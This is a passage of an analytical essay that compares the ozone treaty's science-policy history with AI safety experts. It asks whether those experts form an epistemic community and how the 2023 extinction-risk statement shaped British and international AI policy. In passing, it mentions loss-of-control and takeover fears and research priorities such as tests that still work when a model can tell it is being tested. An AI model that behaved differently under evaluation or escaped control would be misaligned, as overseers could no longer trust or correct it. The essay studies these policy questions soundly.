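Most of the benefits were to health. EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls and about 200,000 with a 50 per cent cut. Sunstein also gives a rough global estimate that the Protocol would prevent only 333,500 skin cancer deaths by 2060. Either most of the American deaths fall after 2060 or the two studies rest on very different assumptions. The American total also depends on a low discount rate, the rate at which analysts reduce the value of later benefits. Sunstein concedes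 that EPA may have had an interest in a favourable answer, but argues that what matters is what officials believed.

Cost-benefit analysis is a weaker rival to the scientific explanation than it appears, because the estimated benefits depended on a causal chain from CFCs to chlorine to ozone loss to cancer, which scientists including Molina and Rowland had supplied. The State Department had also set out principles for a treaty by November 1986. The Council of Economic Advisers' study came the following year, during the fight over whether to abandon those principles. The economists helped save a policy that other officials had already written, and they may have been persuasive because they were not part of the ozone network.

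The costs of cutting CFCs explain Britain's position better than the benefits do. Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people, so a British official who believed the American models should have seen benefits per head comparable to those in the United States. But the United States had already given up CFC aerosols, while CFC exports mattered to Britain's foreign earnings and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers.

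By 1986, American CFC producers had commercial reasons to support international controls. They had made progress on substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and they could expect to beat foreign competitors in a market for replacements. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join the agreement so that production would not move to states outside it. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed the alternatives in secret. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) argues that scholars who describe regulation as forcing technology on companies miss how much power companies had because they controlled that technology, though he grants that the usual account is partly true.

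Benedick replies that the Protocol set targets that the best technology available in 1987 could not meet, and that it made research into substitutes profitable by guaranteeing that CFCs would decline. Four months after Montreal, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. The two accounts are probably true of different years. American producers could see replacements coming in 1986, and the treaty then gave them a reason to develop them faster.

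DuPont's decision in March 1988 to give up CFCs is harder to explain by profit alone. The company's prospects for substitutes cannot have changed much in the fortnight after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, but the evidence had changed a great deal. Substitutes may explain why DuPont could afford to give up CFCs, and the panel's report explains why it did so that month. Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, finds both the profit story and the epistemic community story inadequate and prefers to follow events in order. The DuPont decision supports this approach, because each story accounts for only part of it.

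### How much the science explains, and when

Ozone depletion became a problem for governments almost entirely because of scientific research. Nobody can see or feel the stratosphere thinning, and no company or ministry had a reason to look. Without that research, the hole would probably still have opened around 1979, but scientists would have started looking for a cause only after the damage was apparent.

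Scientists' influence only partly explains the treaty itself. The 50 per cent cut was a compromise between the American demand for 95 per cent and the European offer of a freeze. Scientists helped make it acceptable at a UNEP meeting in 1987, where they compared how various control strategies would affect the ozone layer. The evidence suggested that a cut of half would keep losses small. But Parson, in a later book that Sunstein quotes, gives most of the credit to activist American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad. Scientists had persuaded these officials, who had American power behind them.

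The strongest case for scientific influence is the treaty's move from a 50 per cent cut in CFCs in 1987 to a full phase-out in 1990. The evidence changed first, and within about two years DuPont and the European Community had changed their positions and governments had tightened the treaty. Cheaper substitutes made this easier, and ICI had by then seen the commercial opportunity in them. But Article 6 required governments to look at the evidence again, and without it the treaty might have stayed at 50 per cent for much longer.

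Science was never the main issue for poorer countries. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the negotiations that ozone was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution. The parties answered that objection in London by agreeing to pay, not through the assessment panels.

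## Do AI safety experts form an epistemic community?

Two studies have applied the term "epistemic community" to different groups of AI experts. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied it to everyone who works on AI or campaigns about its effects, from research engineers to charity workers, although he concentrated on company and university laboratories in the United States and Europe. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) used it for the smaller AI safety field, whose members try to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe.

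In Haas's terms, AI researchers as a whole look more like a profession than an epistemic community. The AI safety field has a common purpose, but it is less clear that it has an agreed body of knowledge. Counting only those who agree as members would make any finding of consensus circular. A fairer test is to assess how far everyone with recognised expertise, including the sceptics, agrees on each of Haas's four criteria. On that test, the field has strong common values but much weaker agreement on evidence and policy.

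### Values

Ahmed and colleagues trace the field to a few connected ideas. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Longtermism is the view that decisions today should give heavy weight to the interests of people in the far future. Many people who hold these views worry about existential risks, threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

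The study examines how web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions spread and reinforce the field's beliefs. It opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads a book on superintelligence, takes a job building language models and reads the forums' safety papers in their spare time. Many real members enter the field in a similar way. They have similar training and a common culture, which is much of what Cross means by cohesion.

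Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community more loosely than Haas does. They look for shared values and ways of producing knowledge, not for a common policy goal, so their study is good evidence on values but weaker evidence on the other criteria. They also leave out "AI ethics" researchers and campaigners, who emphasise harms that AI already causes and whom many people see as opponents of the safety field. Those researchers also have recognised expertise, but different priorities.

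The field's boundaries are also unclear. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares belonging to it with being a progressive or a conservative, which takes shared concerns but no formal step. He thinks this helps the field's credibility, because a group is hard to dismiss as insular when its members come from many countries and disciplines and some of them would lose money under strict rules.

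The AI safety field largely meets the criterion on values. AI researchers as a whole do not.

### Causal beliefs

The best-known evidence on what AI researchers believe about the risks comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed them four times. Its staff contact the researchers they can find who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, and pay them to reply. They keep the invitation vague to avoid mainly attracting people who already worry about extinction. The table combines figures from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

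| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

AI Impacts collected responses in December 2024, well before the AI incidents of 2026, but did not publish the results until September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then excluded those from people it had invited by mistake.

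In 2022, AI Impacts added the main question, which asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some randomly chosen respondents get a version limited to the next hundred years, and others get one in which the cause is people's inability to control advanced AI. The 2016 survey asked only about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as an example.

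The median therefore covers more than extinction, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it does not know how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. People who quote the result often mention only extinction. For example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence with current methods, told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster, that the median researcher sees roughly a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all".

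A median of 10 per cent does not show that respondents agreed, because it would be the same if everybody had answered 10 or if a handful had answered 10 and the rest had split evenly between zero and 90. The answers varied widely. In 2024, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The mean was 18.3 per cent, well above the median, because some respondents gave very high figures.

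The doubling of the median since 2023 also exaggerates the change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the 2023 survey, reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, had already put the risk at 10 per cent or more. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a small share of respondents change their answers. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

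Nine in ten of the researchers contacted in 2024 did not answer, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. This kind of selection can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that people attending a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate between 40 and 60 per cent before it began. But AI Impacts has good evidence against this bias in its own survey. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent, as the full sample.

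That answer weakens the survey as evidence of an epistemic community. In Haas's account, members' causal beliefs come from their analysis of a problem. If people who have barely considered the problem give the same figure as everyone else, the figure probably doesn't come from analysis. The survey does show that concern is common in the profession, which was worth knowing because people had often claimed that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

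The survey provides much less information about how a catastrophe would happen. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions did not specify any mechanism. The results suggest that respondents did not all have the same one in mind. In 2023 the median was 10 per cent for a catastrophe caused by loss of control, but 5 per cent for one caused by AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the first figure should not be higher. However, different people answered the two versions, and respondents' use of round numbers may explain part of the gap.

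Researchers also disagree about the "intelligence explosion", a step in some accounts of how people would lose control of AI. The argument is that AI systems that do nearly all research would speed up progress, including progress in AI, more than tenfold within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which half the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong and 29 per cent thought it was probably right. In 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being right.

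Prominent experts disagree even more than the survey's respondents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects their estimates of the risk, which refer to somewhat different outcomes and periods. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9 per cent, Yoshua Bengio at 20, Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20, and Yann LeCun at less than 0.01. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, so a difference in competence does not explain their disagreement.

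LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people overstate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. He most fears "capture and centralized control of AI", because he expects AI to filter most of the information people receive. If he is right, rules that leave a few approved companies in charge of advanced AI would make the main problem worse. He therefore disagrees with Bengio and Hinton about what would cause harm as well as how likely it is, and a ministry that consulted all three would get incompatible advice.

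Different estimates would matter less if the experts agreed on the process. Chemists in the 1980s disagreed about how much ozone CFCs would destroy, but they had a specific chain of reactions to argue about. AI safety experts agree on an outline, in which companies build systems more capable than people without knowing how to make them safe. The experts still dispute the details. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) acknowledges that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", including questions about risks and how to reduce them. So the field only partly meets the criterion on causal beliefs.

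### Standards of evidence

Members of an epistemic community can disagree about a finding and still agree on what would settle it. Ozone scientists, for example, could fly instruments into the Antarctic stratosphere and measure chlorine. AI safety experts can measure what existing systems do, but their most serious warnings are about systems nobody has built, so they can't test those warnings directly.

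Some forecasts about AI can be checked fairly soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a software task AI models would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert's answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. METR, which measures these task lengths, added a new model to its results in May, before the survey had closed. Forecasters who are often right on such questions earn some trust, but nobody can build a similar record on human extinction.

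Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk, because these rest on personal judgement and look more exact than they are when stated as numbers. Analysts can derive a probability from the frequency of similar past events or from a well-tested theory, and neither exists for extinction by AI. In 2025 they argued that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, and will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They would rather make society resilient to failures than try to limit who has powerful AI.

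The surveys give them some support. In 2024 researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but every occupation only by 2098. The two questions are nearly the same, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. It also discusses an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts knows of no other study that found this effect.

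Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that nobody can avoid making them, because even a government that leaves AI alone is relying on a guess about the future, usually an unstated one. This is a fair argument for investigating the risk, but a weaker basis for deciding how strict a rule should be.

Claims that a system is safe are hard to test too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains that most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers have to show that it will not do something, even when someone is trying to make it. A 99.9 per cent success rate is excellent for most purposes but useless if the remaining 0.1 per cent includes a disaster. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but they have accident records and know how parts can break.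 Navaie also cites Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people can use a general-purpose system in endlessly many ways, so no finite set of tests can cover them all.

Navaie also checked ten safety papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations at some length. He coded this small sample himself, so it is only weak evidence of the field's habits. But he wrote the paper to propose a code of evidence for the field, which suggests he doesn't think it has one yet.

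Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, similarly argues that there is no established process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy, and wants NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to provide one. The closest thing to a formal agreement among AI safety experts is the Singapore Consensus, which came out of meetings Singapore organised in April 2025 and May 2026.

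The first edition sorted safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. More than a hundred people from thirteen countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to the second edition. They added a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, because recent incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

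The Singapore Consensus is quite specific. It calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, ways to check companies' oversight when they use one AI system to supervise another, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove from models that anyone can download. But its contributors agree on which questions remain open, not on the answers. By making better tests a priority, they acknowledge that current tests cannot settle some of the most important disputes.

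AI safety experts do not yet share standards of evidence, as members of an epistemic community must, but they agree on which evidence they lack, which is a useful start.

### A shared policy goal

AI researchers agree most readily that there should be more safety research. In a 2016 survey, 47 per cent wanted the field to give it higher priority. The figure was 68 per cent in a later survey by a different team, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent wanted more or much more of it.

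Researchers split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop. The 2024 survey asked what global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Support for a much slower pace had grown only from 5 to 9 per cent. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, after a summer of serious AI incidents, and that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. That sample is too small to show that opinion has changed.

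Researchers who want more safety work often have dangers other than extinction in mind. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought AI helping to spread false information was cause for substantial or extreme concern, but only 46 per cent thought the same of powerful AI systems with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Remedies for deepfakes have little in common with remedies for loss of control.

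The Singapore Consensus deliberately stops short of policy, and its 2026 edition describes itself as "not a policy document". It argues that developers need stronger incentives and accountability, but it does not propose which authority should impose duties on them or what the penalties should be. It treats clear "red lines" for AI behaviour as something researchers still have to define. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, and describes company practices that fit them. The Singapore Consensus also explains that agreement on research was possible because research serves every party with little or no competitive disadvantage. A binding rule would put some party at a disadvantage, so agreement on research is weak evidence that the same people would agree on a rule.

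Even the most worried experts propose different remedies. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, summarises interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says companies don't need to coordinate to slow down and could simply stop on their own. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Neel Nanda stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work reduces the risk. These are all reasonable responses to the same fear, but a minister could not combine them into one law.

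Belfield's examples show that AI experts have agreed on more specific goals before. Thousands of researchers signed a letter in 2015 expressing concern about weapons that select and kill targets without human control, and in 2018 about fifty boycotted a South Korean university until it promised not to work on them. He credits this activism with putting the weapons firmly on the international agenda, though it had not produced a ban. That campaign opposed a recognisable kind of weapon, whereas the 2023 extinction-risk statement asked governments to prioritise a risk without specifying any measure. The field therefore meets Haas's policy criterion for research but not for rules.

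### Experts who work for AI companies

Haas's definition does not exclude people who work for a company with a stake in the outcome. But observers need a way to tell whether the experts' goals came from their knowledge or their employers' interests.

The problem is larger for AI than it was for ozone. Ozone scientists had to persuade DuPont's managers, who were outside their network. But some of the people who warn about AI also build it, and a few run the companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Belfield lists OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, among the research groups that the AI community set up to study AI's effects on society.

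Companies might gain from these warnings. A claim that a product could end the world also advertises its power, and some sceptics argue that fear of doom could lead to rules that favour large firms over small ones. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that executives tend to soften their fears in public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind instead invited viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

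Some of the warnings clearly go against the companies' interests. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly supported Coxon's concern and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. Both were giving opinions about their own employers' products, which they know well, but their views are not typical of company staff. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and says that safety teams are overrepresented among them. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds names.

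The decline in publishing also weakens the experts' claim to authoritative knowledge. The staff of a few companies have the best evidence about the most advanced systems, and outsiders can check less of it. Independent bodies could help, but Bommasani concedes that even NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money and has industry figures among its leaders. He thinks the conference can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules.

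Belfield notes that AI researchers also have bargaining power, since nearly all are employees, and skilled ones are scarce and can threaten to leave. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a project for the US Defense Department, and within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Their influence came from bargaining power. A union could have had the same success without any special knowledge, so a test of Haas's theory should leave such cases out.

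AI experts who work for companies can still belong to an epistemic community, but their policy successes are weaker evidence of its influence. When a government adopts a measure that both an AI company's safety staff and its management wanted, the outcome doesn't show which of them persuaded it. The informative cases are the ones where the experts asked for something that would have cost their employers money.

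## What did the 2023 extinction-risk statement change?

In spring 2023, AI experts published two warnings ten weeks apart. Signers of the March pause letter wanted companies to stop training their most advanced systems for six months, which would have cost the companies money. Signers of the May extinction-risk statement, who included the heads of three leading AI companies, did not ask for any particular measure. Politicians quoted the May statement for months, but it is harder to show that it changed what they did.

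### A pause letter and a single sentence

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called for every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also proposed policies including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits and liability for harm. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio signed it within days, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded.

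No leading laboratory paused. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported at the time that the White House press secretary would not say whether the administration wanted Congress to regulate AI. A year later, Frazier judged that the letter had won headlines but done nothing to slow AI's momentum.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its own warning, the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." The organisers thought that experts found it difficult to voice their worst fears about AI, and that a very short text would make it easier. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement, they said they hoped to widen the range of opinions that people treat as respectable. They also had to persuade major industry figures to speak publicly, according to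 ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). Professors from Chinese universities signed, as did Bill Gates, a US congressman and a former UN disarmament chief. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist. The Center sorted its list into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", but the scientists included two company heads, Hassabis and Amodei, while Altman was among the notable figures.

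The statement named a priority but no policy. Its comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war do not imply one either, since governments deal with the first through vaccines and disease surveillance and the second through treaties and deterrence. People who wanted to ban advanced AI and people who wanted to sell it could both sign. In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, new institutions and global action, but the statement people signed included none of these.

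The vagueness probably explains why so many people signed. It also makes the statement a poor policy tool in Haas's terms, because it contains neither a cause nor a remedy. The Future of Life Institute returned to specific demands in September 2025, when it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. That call has 134,015 signatures.

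### What came before the statement

The British government under Rishi Sunak changed its approach more visibly than any other in 2023, but much of the change came before the statement was published on 30 May.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| Late March | British white paper leaves AI to existing regulators |
| April | Britain announces a Foundation Model Taskforce |
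| 19 May | Press reports Sunak's call for "guardrails" on AI |
| 24 May | Sunak discusses existential threats with three company heads |
| 30 May | Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces an international AI safety summit |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |

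As late as 13 May, LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reported a complaint by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had advised Downing Street, that ministers favoured a light touch even though civil servants had warned that AI could create an existential threat. Ministers had therefore already received the warning from the government's own staff and had not acted on it.

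The tone changed within days, and by 19 May Sunak was saying that companies had to develop AI "safely and securely, and with guardrails in place" (The National, 2023). On 24 May he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and their joint account, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. All three CEOs signed the extinction-risk statement, which came out six days later.

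So Sunak did not learn about extinction risk from the published statement, though he may well have heard about it from people who signed it, since the company heads were talking to him while the Center was presumably still collecting names. This makes it difficult to separate the influence of an expert network from that of three executives who met him in Downing Street. Sunak was also courting the industry. Two days after that meeting, he discussed growth with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023).

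Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, later explained its timing to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He pointed to products already in use, such as ChatGPT. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Neither governments nor the companies could predict what those models would be able to do. His explanation did not mention the statement.

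Clifford's explanation fits the theory's starting point, a government that does not understand a problem, but he was extrapolating from investment rather than relaying a scientific finding. His explanation also suggests that ChatGPT was the shock that sent governments looking for advice. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, likewise credit ChatGPT's 2022 launch with prompting an unprecedented wave of policy responses.

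Observers disagreed about which warning had moved Sunak. Sanchez-Graells, in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023), thought the recent extinction claims had "jolted" him into action. Dragos Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on its AI law, told ITPro Today (*World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit*, 2023) that Sunak began sounding the alarm only after the March letter. Neither was in a position to know. The dates fit Tudorache's account better, but they fit equally well with the possibility that ChatGPT or the company heads influenced Sunak.

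### Who repeated the warning

Politicians cited the statement quickly and often, which is the best evidence that it had some effect. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported that Sunak shared it online the day it appeared and told broadcasters that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He announced the summit eight days later in the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. The announcement cites the previous week's warning by leading experts and repeats the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons, but does not use the word "extinction".

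Eight days is a short time to plan an international summit, so the planning had probably begun earlier. Clifford dated Sunak's decision only to "the summer". But the statement gave Sunak a public reason for holding the summit and some of the language he used to justify it.

Sunak gave the statement weight because of who had signed it. McGrath (2023), in *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*, quotes him as saying that "the creators themselves" had described risks on that scale. He meant the companies, which he said he had been bringing together to discuss guardrails. Their authority comes from building the product and would exist even if academic researchers were divided. It also exposes them to the suspicion of commercial motives that the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the day the statement appeared.

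Altman's later conduct gives the suspicion some support. He told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential" but was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. AI Now is a critic of the industry, but the contrast still matters because supporting the statement required nothing of company heads, while a specific rule would have bound them.

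Sunak was less definite when journalists pressed him. According to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he answered a question about existential risk at London Tech Week in June by talking about jobs and misuse, then mentioned risks that "some would call existential". Hassabis, whom the article describes as a government adviser on AI, was beside him. Clifford made the same distinction in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). He thought the signatories were worried about a new kind of intelligence greater than ours, but he was at least as concerned about bioweapons and cyberattacks in the near term.

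Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address on 13 September (ANSA, 2023). She proposed a body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with "scientists, tech companies and independent experts all around the table" (Science Business, *Artificial intelligence start-ups get easier access to EU supercomputers*). Neither the pause letter nor the statement had asked for such a panel, so the idea came from elsewhere. Because European policymakers had by then been working on their AI law for about five years, the statement cannot have put AI regulation on their agenda, although it may have helped to add a global expert panel.

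The statement had less effect on the Biden administration. White House answers to questions about AI risk had become more serious between March and May, as the newsletter post *Extinction risk* noted, but Vice-President Kamala Harris had met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, before the statement was published. In October, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), a statement by the president's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, argued that concerns about extinction should not distract governments from the harms AI was already causing. The committee's members had official posts and recognised expertise, but they did not share the signatories' priority. The theory predicts that a government hearing competing experts will choose on political grounds, and the administration mostly kept its existing priorities.

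The signatories clearly reached the second of the five levels of influence, agenda, in Britain, but only partly in Brussels and hardly at all in Washington. Even in Britain, the emphasis on extreme risks has a rival explanation. Joe White, the UK's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7. Critics in the same article thought he wanted to attract technology companies and raise Britain's standing. If they were right, the experts gave him a subject that suited his other aims.

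### What governments agreed at Bletchley

*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that in October 2023 Sunak tried to get other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, but they did not mention extinction.

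One passage, quoted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), is closer to what the experts feared. It attributes substantial risks to misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the safety field's word for making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Governments had therefore put the field's vocabulary into a diplomatic text, next to more familiar concerns about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. That counts as agreed text, the third level of influence.

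Clifford acknowledged that the negotiators had to keep the Declaration "relatively high-level". Governments had disagreed at first about what frontier AI was, and they left open whether companies should let anyone download powerful models. He told MPs that in the summer he would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. As an organiser he had reason to present the summit as a success, but the goal he described was modest.

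Clifford also described a voluntary agreement that went further than the Declaration, in which nine companies agreed to let the G7 countries and a few partners test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. China was not part of it, because Chinese and Western AI companies serve separate markets and Britain would discuss such intrusive tests only with countries it trusted on security. The ministers also commissioned a scientific report chaired by Bengio, which gave experts a continuing role in the summits.

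### Institutes in place of laws

Sunak quoted the statement in full on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He immediately added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He then argued that leaders had to act because so many of the biggest developers were worried. But he chose "not to rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood, and announced an AI Safety Institute instead.

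Uncertainty made Sunak receptive to experts, as the theory predicts, but he also used it as a reason not to legislate. Haas recognised this as one way politicians use expert advice. The statement made it easier because it proposed no measure for him to accept or refuse. Tudorache said it made no sense to see a substantial risk from AI "and then you do nothing about it". That is too harsh, because Britain did create a well-funded public body, but the body had no power to stop a company from doing anything.

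The money for the institute also came before the statement. Britain had announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April, with an initial £100 million, to help the country build and adopt safe AI. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and later turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's purpose and staff changed after May. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written in April about the dangers of "God-like AI", became its chair and cited the extinction-risk statement when he asked researchers to join. Bengio became an adviser, the Center for AI Safety became a partner organisation, and David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who works on extinction risk, joined the staff.

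Members of the safety network took official posts, as Haas predicted, and the work of the body they joined moved towards their concerns. This is the strongest evidence for the theory in the episode. The statement probably helped them get those posts, but Hogarth had made his case in a newspaper before it was published. It also matters for Haas's theory whether people who shared the network's beliefs would have got the posts if the companies had opposed them. We can't tell from this evidence, because the heads of the three companies welcomed the government's plans and agreed to work with the taskforce.

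The United States announced its own AI safety institute in November 2023, and Japan created one in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues describe all three as technical government bodies, heavily influenced by the British process, that concentrate on testing advanced models and have no regulatory powers. The American institute was much smaller, with $10 million and about a dozen staff. The EU's AI Office has regulatory powers, but they come from the EU's AI law. The institutes are therefore a change at the fourth level, new institutions, and they are the most lasting result of 2023, though the governments that founded them later changed their priorities. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

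### The later summits and the American order

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and the UK Government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) said the summit would build on the Bletchley Declaration. At the summit, sixteen companies pledged to publish how they would manage severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. The pledge was more specific than the 2023 statement, but the companies would choose the thresholds themselves and no authority could enforce the pledge.

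Governments then dropped the word "safety" from the summits' titles. Araujo and colleagues anticipated this in 2024, when France, which gave more weight to innovation, reshaped its summit into an "AI Action Summit". In Paris in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Bengio and his colleagues kept a formal role throughout, producing an edition of their scientific report for each summit, but experts had lost much of their influence over the agenda, and safety was no longer the main reason governments were meeting.

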